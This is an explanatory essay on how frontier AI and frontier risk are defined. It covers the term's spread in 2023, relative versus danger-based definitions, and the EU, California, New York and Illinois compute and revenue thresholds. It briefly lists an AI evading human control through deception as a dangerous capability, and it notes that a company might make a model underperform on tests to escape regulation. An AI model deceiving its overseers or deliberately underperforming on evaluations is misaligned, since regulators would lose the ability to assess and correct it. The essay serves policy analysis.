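# What counts as frontier AI and frontier risk, and why job losses are treated separately

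## Where the term frontier AI came from

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at any given time. The term spread in 2023 among AI companies, researchers and governments. Examples that year were OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March, and Google's Gemini, announced in May and launched in December. Frontier risk refers to the severe harms that such models might make possible, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The fear that machines will put people out of work is far older than either term, and governments have mostly handled it separately from frontier risk.

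### Foundation models and narrow AI

GPT-4 and Gemini are both foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced that term at Stanford University in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It refers to any model that developers train on broad data, generally at scale, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and BERT, a language model that Google used in its search engine. They thought the existing term "language model" was too narrow, because the same methods also worked on images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" came closer, but it didn't convey that someone still has to adapt the model before it does a particular job.

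Developers build such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts missing words or, in the GPT models, the next word. It starts by guessing at random and improves as it sees more data. The method can use so much text because nobody has to label it by hand; the text itself contains the right answers. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, curated dataset, either to specialise it or to make it behave as the company and its users want. According to the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023), models learn most of their core capabilities in pre-training.

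Some of those capabilities came as a surprise. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. At that size, users found they could give the model a new task by describing it in ordinary language. OpenAI had neither trained the model for this ability nor anticipated it. Bommasani and colleagues call this emergence. They also pointed out that when many products are built on one foundation model, all of them inherit its defects.

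Narrow AI is software for a single task or a small set of tasks. The UK government's examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures. A narrow system can be very powerful at its task, but GPT-4 could attempt a far wider range of tasks. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's results on many exams written for people, which it had not been specifically trained for. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated US bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. It also got the top mark in Advanced Placement biology and art history, and correctly answered 77% of the theory questions for an advanced sommelier certificate. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, its rating was below the 5th percentile. So a "general-purpose" model can attempt almost anything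 in its medium, but it isn't necessarily equally good at everything. OpenAI ran these tests itself and found that a minority of the questions had appeared in the training data. For each exam, it calculated one score with those questions and one without, and reported the lower.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A developer can raise the total by using more or faster chips, or by training for longer. The UK government estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over the decade to 2023. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows in its November 2026 update that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

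Companies spend this money because the returns are partly predictable. They rely on regularities known as scaling laws. For GPT-4, OpenAI used L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows and levels off towards c, the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI estimated a, b and c by fitting the curve to smaller models that had used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main training run began, and the forecast was accurate.

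A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. OpenAI also had some success predicting how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems of a given difficulty, but it excluded the 15 hardest problems and warned that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. The UK government said that average scores rise fairly steadily with scale, but that nobody could reliably predict which specific new abilities a larger model would gain. It also noted that better algorithms had each year roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance.

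Compute is therefore a rough guide to capability and even less reliable as a guide to danger. It appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders often can't calculate it themselves. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so anyone comparing the model with a legal threshold has to use estimates.

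### How the term spread in 2023

At the start of the year the usual policy term was still "foundation model". In April the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of public money. In June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair the taskforce and that it would lead research on AI safety.

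On 6 July 2023, 24 researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that defined frontier AI at length (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They applied the term to highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's AI Act was already using that phrase in its own sense. They also left out narrow systems, including dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers had set to look for poisons. That program proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such programs better.

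They gave three reasons for treating frontier models as a separate regulatory problem. Dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably prevent a widely used model from causing harm. And a model is much harder to train than to use, so once someone steals it or its developer publishes it, many more people can misuse it than could have made it. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a way to enforce these rules, possibly through licences. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager also wrote a shorter piece, *Frontier AI Regulation*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They expected the rules to apply to only a handful of companies, because a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in compute alone.

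Who coined the term became controversial. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* oversimplified by crediting OpenAI and treating the term as one that industry had made for itself. OpenAI employees were among the July paper's principal authors, and others worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but the lead author was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that company staff's involvement would make readers suspect bias, and called that suspicion healthy.

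The companies took up the word within three weeks. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, shared good practice and exchanging information with governments. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety. It defined these models by capability and breadth, not danger. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members ...*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected the same month to "an undefinable moving-target term" that would leave existing models outside regulation.

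On 7 September the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth explained the change by citing the risks that more capable systems might bring in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The subject was new in Whitehall, where the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June, according to the same report.

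The wording suggests that the government took the term from the July paper rather than from the companies. UKTN (2023), reporting on the taskforce that day, defined frontier models in exactly the words Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had used. Twelve days later a ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), referred to systems that could endanger "public safety and global security", another phrase from the paper. Divya Siddarth, one of the paper's 24 authors, was also joining the taskforce on secondment.

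This changed on 26 September, when the UK government published *AI Safety Summit*, its plans for an international summit, with a definition much closer to the Forum's. *AI Safety Summit* defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day. The Forum had written only "exceed". The government's definition therefore included models already on the market, and the October discussion paper named the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, while other bodies would deal with wider social problems, including mass automation.

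The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also widened the category to include narrow systems that could cause harm and whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. In just under four months, the term had spread from a research paper and an industry body to an agreement between governments that shared few other positions on technology.

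Gemini was not yet available when they met. Google (2023) had announced it in May as a next-generation foundation model that was "still in training". Google launched the first version in three sizes on 6 December, and *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) compared it with GPT-4. The largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects on which OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Google used a new procedure that let Gemini reason more carefully before answering. Google held Ultra back from general release until the following year while it completed its safety checks. For most of 2023, almost nobody outside Google could examine one of the two standard examples of a frontier model, and much of the discussion was about what the next model might be able to do.

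### Technological unemployment

Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply than people. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machinery over it in the 1810s. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the phrase familiar in a 1930 essay, "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", where he described a society that finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it. Keynes thought this was a temporary adjustment on the way to much greater wealth. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin was more pessimistic, predicting in *The End of Work* (1995) that information technology would eliminate tens of millions of jobs in factories, farms and services. Economists agree that new machines destroy particular jobs, but disagree about whether the losses add up to lasting unemployment or whether new kinds of work make up for them.

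Automation is also different from unemployment. In its glossary for the summit, the UK government defined mass automation as software completing tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than humans can. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and when software takes over some of them, the worker may lose the job, keep it, or become more productive in it. The October discussion paper reported examples that could lead to any of these outcomes, including the automation of legal work and higher productivity among call-centre staff.

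Those examples involved the same kind of model that worried the delegates at Bletchley. Hogarth's progress report warned that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks. Such a system could also do some of a programmer's work. Governments put the cyberattack threat on the summit's agenda but sent the effect on jobs elsewhere. This raises the questions of which models count as frontier AI, and which harms count as frontier risks if the loss of a great many jobs to those models does not. Companies, researchers and governments
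defined frontier AI differently within a few months of each other.

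## Defining the frontier by capability or by danger

There are two main kinds of definition of frontier AI. A relative definition compares a model with the best models of the day. A danger-based definition covers any model that could cause severe harm, however it compares with its rivals. Many new models meet both definitions, but an older model can remain dangerous after better models have overtaken it, and then it meets only the second. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), published three years after the Bletchley summit, found that there was still no agreed definition and that some people dismissed the term as hype.

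### Relative definitions

The UK government's "match or exceed" definition compares a model with "today's" most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model comes out. The government adopted this wording while still working out where the frontier lay.

The Frontier Model Forum's original definition, in the joint announcement that Anthropic (2023) also published, was stricter because it required a model to "exceed" the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excludes almost every model on the market, including GPT-4, which was itself one of the most advanced in July 2023. The four founding companies can't have meant this, because they also required members to have deployed frontier models.

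The Frontier Model Forum has since loosened its test. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made this broader than the state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, similarly counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. It also points out that a weakness of measuring the gap in time is that the number of qualifying systems depends on the pace of progress. Very few qualify when progress is slow, because a year's progress then covers a narrow range of scores, and many more qualify when it is fast.

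The European Union has put a relative definition into law. Under Article 3(64) of its AI Act, repeated in *Recital 111*, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and its developer takes on extra duties. The law presumes that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute qualifies. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that "most advanced" is not a fixed level and that it expects the level to change. A developer that disputes its model's classification must prove, for instance with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving a model out.

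### Danger-based definitions

The test in the July 2023 white paper was whether a foundation model could severely endanger public safety. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with minimal instruction
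- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception.

They admitted it wasn't clear where to draw the line. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it, though the list might grow until it overburdened developers. Legislators could instead tell the regulator what to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm a model would add.

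The word "could" matters because many of the paper's precautions, such as assessing risks before training, apply before anyone knows what the model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would come too late for those precautions. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any deployed foundation model was yet dangerous enough, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be. So GPT-4, which the UK definition plainly included, was outside their category or at most on its edge.

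In practice, their definition relies on the relative one, because nobody had a rigorous way of telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. They therefore suggested starting with models that advance the state of the art. They also considered regulating only models expected to outperform the most capable model that had proved safe, but recognized that a new model with a better algorithm might be more dangerous than the safe one even if it used less compute and less data.

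*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that capability is harder to measure than compute, and that risk is harder to measure than capability. Defining frontier AI by risk is still attractive because the rules could then leave out models that are very capable but demonstrably safe.

In October 2023, the US government combined capability and danger in one definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered broadly trained models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. As in the EU, models with safeguards were still covered.

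### A model that falls behind

Suppose a company releases model A, which beats every other model on general tests and can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Two years later, a rival releases model B, which is better at everything.

Under the UK definition, A is a frontier model for two years and stops being one when B comes out. Under the Forum's current definition, A remains one for another twelve months, until B has been widely deployed for a year. Under the danger-based definition, A's status doesn't change in year three, because it can still give the same instructions. It may even be a greater threat by then if more people can use it.

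A model can also leave the danger-based category, but not because a rival overtakes it. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier AI "a dynamic category" and expected models to drop out as society's defences improved or researchers understood the risks better. For example, if every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders reliably, A's instructions would be less useful to a terrorist.

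Frontier models fall behind quickly. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B as models at or near the frontier in August 2024. The following year, a study for the European Commission's research service used GPT-4o to illustrate the minimum standard for high-impact capabilities. Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model after it falls behind.

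Toner and Fist analysed this conflict after a series of workshops held in the summer of 2023 by two think tanks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security. They thought the relative definition was closer to what people ordinarily mean by a frontier, because a danger-based category would eventually fill with models far behind the state of the art. But danger was the reason for regulating these models. They also distinguished a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes some models slightly behind. The Forum has moved from a thin frontier to a thicker one.

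Toner and Fist preferred the relative definition, although Fist had co-written the July paper with 23 others. Much of their reasoning concerned what the US government could do at the time. Agencies had few people who understood frontier AI, and experts had not agreed on a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so licences and compulsory testing seemed premature. But the government could start collecting information, and Toner and Fist suggested a registry where developers would report a model's training compute, test results and security practices.

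A relative definition suits a registry, since governments know least about the newest models, but it is much less suited to rules against misuse. It would make little sense for a company's duty to block instructions for biological weapons to lapse because a competitor had released a better model. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably have to manage both kinds of risk, and that one set of rules might not be enough.

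If the problem is regulators' ignorance, lawmakers could write it into the definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls this an epistemic element. A model would count as frontier until regulators understood it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act is a precedent, since it requires a licence for any chemical not on the government's list of known substances. Under such a rule, model A might leave the category in year two even though it was still dangerous and still the best model. Other laws would then have to deal with the danger. Someone would also have to decide when regulators understood a model well enough.

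The EU AI Act contains this conflict. It defines systemic risk as risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. If A's developer convinced the European Commission that A had never matched those models or no longer did, A would pose no systemic risk in the legal sense, even though its capabilities had not changed. As a partial remedy, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, considering factors such as its number of users and the tools it can access. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

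### Models that escape regulation

Andrew Strait's complaint about a moving target was a fair description of the Forum's original wording. Infosecurity Magazine reported that several critics also suspected the companies of wanting to postpone regulation and keep it away from products they were already selling. The British government's wording partly met the objection, but it does not resolve the case of model A after year three.

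How much this matters depends on the rules for models outside the category. In the EU, a model that no longer counts as posing systemic risk is still a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, unless the model is open-source, keep technical documentation. But the developer would no longer have to test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents or protect the model against theft, which are the important duties for a model like A. Britain had far fewer rules for models outside the category in 2023. The government referred other AI harms to the work set out in its white paper on regulation, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper made no regulatory changes. Strait's objection was therefore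 stronger in Britain than it would be under the EU's later rules.

Another solution is to use a standard that doesn't change. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with a specified, very large amount of compute. If Model A met that standard, it would stay in the category permanently. So would every later model that met it, including cheap and harmless ones, and more models would qualify each year as technology improved. Legislators removed this test from the final bill and added a minimum training cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* suggests the simpler approach of keeping "frontier AI" for the most advanced models of the moment, without assuming that governance should cover only those models.

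Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Gina Helfrich, of the University of Edinburgh, has argued for rejecting it. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on Schneier on Security, objects to the metaphor because the idea of an open frontier helped to justify land grabs and imperialism in the United States, and could give AI companies similar licence. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but a new name wouldn't settle which models belong in the category. Biden's order used "dual-use foundation models" and the EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and policymakers in both places still had to decide where to draw the boundary.

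### Uneven capability

A relative definition works only if models can be ranked, but a model may be excellent at one task and poor at another, as GPT-4's exam results showed. The phrase "match or exceed the capabilities" does not specify how many capabilities a model has to match. There may be dozens of frontier models if matching the leaders at one task is enough, but there may be none if a model must match them at everything and one company leads in programming while another leads in biology.

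Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to solve this for the EU. Theirs is the study that used GPT-4o as its minimum standard. They collected the results of more than 30 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (M), which covers general knowledge; GPQA-diamond (G), made up of science questions that can take an expert over half an hour; the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH (H); and HumanEval (C), which tests programming. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others. A statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpreted this combination as general capability. With each result expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula was:

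Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30H + 1.98C − 5.25

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as a reference model of the regulator's choice. GPT-4o's score was 0.99.

Two invented models show how this scoring treats uneven ability. Model X gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval. Its score is 1.30, so it qualifies as frontier. Model Y gets 75%, 60%, 60% and 45% on the same tests. Its score is 0.93, so it does not qualify. Y is considerably better at science, which might matter more to someone trying to make a weapon, but X's advantage in programming outweighs this in the score. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged that the result is only as general as the tests behind it, and that programming tests do not show how capable a model is in biology.

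Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended updating the tests and the reference model every six months, because a test can stop separating the leading models. They thought this might happen to HumanEval by May 2025. As the standard rises, older models drop out of the frontier, as model A does. A company could deliberately make its model do badly on the tests to avoid regulation, but Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the damage to its reputation would discourage this, since customers look at the same scores.

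The danger-based definition works better for models with uneven abilities, because a model needs only one sufficiently dangerous capability to qualify. The Forum's current definition has some of this advantage, since a model can qualify through "high-risk capability assessments" as well as ordinary benchmarks. A model with mediocre general scores and unusual skill at cyberattacks might therefore count.

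### Dangerous narrow models

Both families of definitions normally leave out narrow models, however dangerous. Besides preferring targeted rules, Anderljung and colleagues thought existing laws should already cover someone who builds a program to find toxic molecules, since that person intends the result or can at least foresee it. The case for frontier regulation rests largely on capabilities that surprise the developer. Anderljung and colleagues did include any foundation model that someone could fine-tune into a severe threat in one narrow field.

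Their argument is weaker for a program with a beneficial purpose, whose makers may not intend or foresee its misuse. Toner and Fist left open whether an advanced version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, should count as frontier AI, since it could pose serious risks but is very different from the general-purpose models people usually have in mind. The UK government kept narrow systems out of its definition of frontier AI but allowed some of them onto the summit's agenda, because nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. It added that a general model might use narrow ones as tools.

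The EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply only to models with a broad range of abilities. The European Commission's guidelines exclude models that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, even if their developers used an enormous amount of compute. The same reasoning would exclude a model that could only design proteins. Biden's order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests generalising this approach, with one threshold for general capability and others for particular kinds of risk. The rules could then cover a dangerous narrow model without classifying it as general-purpose.

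### The World Internet Conference definition

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposed a much wider definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The report defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with systems built on them. These systems include agents (which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help), groups of agents working together, and embodied AI, such as robots and vehicles. The report's co-leads came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

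This is still a relative definition, but it allows a separate frontier for each specialised field. A successor to AlphaFold could qualify by being the best at predicting protein structures. Read literally, the definition also covers the world's best chess program. The report adds that frontier AI "typically" has a foundation model with a broad range of abilities at its core. This suggests that the definition is not meant to cover chess programs, but the report gives no rule for excluding them.

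Definitions of frontier AI have expanded to include systems as well as models. The UK's 2023 definition referred only to models, but the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 covered "models or systems", as does *Frontier AI Auditing*. The EU has reached a similar result without adding a new category. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, but its existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them.

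The World Internet Conference also rejects fixed thresholds for compute or parameter count. Its frontier shifts with technical progress and with how people use a model, including the tools and permissions they give it. The other definitions mostly overlook the second factor. Model A might be unremarkable as a chatbot in year four, but if a company connected it to laboratory equipment and let it run experiments unsupervised, the combination might be new and dangerous.

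Such a flexible definition works for a report that surveys risks and makes recommendations, but it would be hard to enforce as law. A developer planning a training run could not tell whether the finished model would count as frontier AI, and the answer might change whenever a customer gave the model a new tool.

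## Legal thresholds based on training compute and company size

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted the kind of fixed threshold that the World Internet Conference rejects. Their laws single out general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The three US states reserve their strictest rules for developers that also have large revenues. A company can calculate its training compute and revenue without testing what its model can do.

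Neither figure measures danger. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that rules built on such layers of proxies can stop serving their purpose. Developers may also work around the threshold, for instance by stopping a training run just short of it. Training compute is still better than other simple, objective measures, such as a model's parameter count or the size of its training dataset, because it tracks performance more closely and is difficult to manipulate.

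### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a reasonable estimate needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

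Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters.

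Developers choose N and D before training begins, so they can tell in advance whether a model will cross a threshold. For a "mixture of experts" model, N should count only the parameters used on each token, because only part of the network processes each one. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them at a time would need about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens. It would be under the EU threshold despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

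The formula is less accurate for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones, because producing the answers also takes compute. This stage matters more now than when lawmakers chose their thresholds, and the state laws explicitly count its compute.

### The EU threshold

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Article 51* explains. The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

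Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer can contest the presumption at the same time, but only on the basis of the model's capabilities. For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on badly chosen data and got a mediocre result could submit the model's poor benchmark results and ask the Commission to reclassify it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

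Developers' right to rebut the presumption partly compensates for the threshold becoming outdated. As the leading models improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP falls further behind them, so its developer can more easily show that it isn't among the most advanced. But every developer has to make this case separately, and the Commission has to assess each one.

Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an initial threshold and says it should change with technology and be supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the whole law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold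 a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in August, when the rules became enforceable. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

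### California, New York and Illinois

The American figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which used it as a temporary test for its reporting rules until the Commerce Department could replace it. The order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, but state laws adopted only the general one.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, build on one another:

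- A foundation model has a broad training dataset and general output, and can adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
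- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, covering such things as the model's intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

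The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

Companies that adapt other people's models may fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. If a firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with a tiny fraction of that amount, the result is a frontier model, because the total includes the original training run. But the firm did not use 10²⁶ operations itself, so it is apparently not a frontier developer and has none of these duties.

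An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents' objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The final law still includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require new legislation.

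New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A cost minimum narrows a law over time because the same amount of compute gets cheaper. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the cost minimum and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

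The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now have almost the same wording as California's. The remaining differences are in the duties. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the office's running costs. The act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research, which California's law does not.

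Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but large developers must also pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York requires these audits.

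| | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Exceptions to the threshold | Who can change the threshold | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | None | The developer can rebut it; the Commission can designate models below it | The Commission | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Above $500 million for the strictest duties | None | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state agency | January 2026 |
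| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Academic research at New York universities | The legislature; a state office can recommend changes | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | None | The legislature; a state agency can recommend changes | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

These laws can apply to developers based elsewhere. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. For the same reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

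### Federal proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has proposed a federal definition that would use the states' threshold. It first appeared in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they developed as part of the same project. The House referred the bill to two committees. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, described the federal government as still working through these questions.

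*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a federal bill that would define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let the Commerce Department adjust that figure by regulation. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers. The power to adjust the threshold would make the federal definition easier to update than the state ones. The federal definition could also influence California's, because SB 53 directs the state agency that reviews its definitions to align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

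The White House also has a framework, which followed a June 2026 executive order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system, but by mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. Compute thresholds at least avoid this problem, because a developer can compare the published number with its own training plan.

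### Capable models below the thresholds

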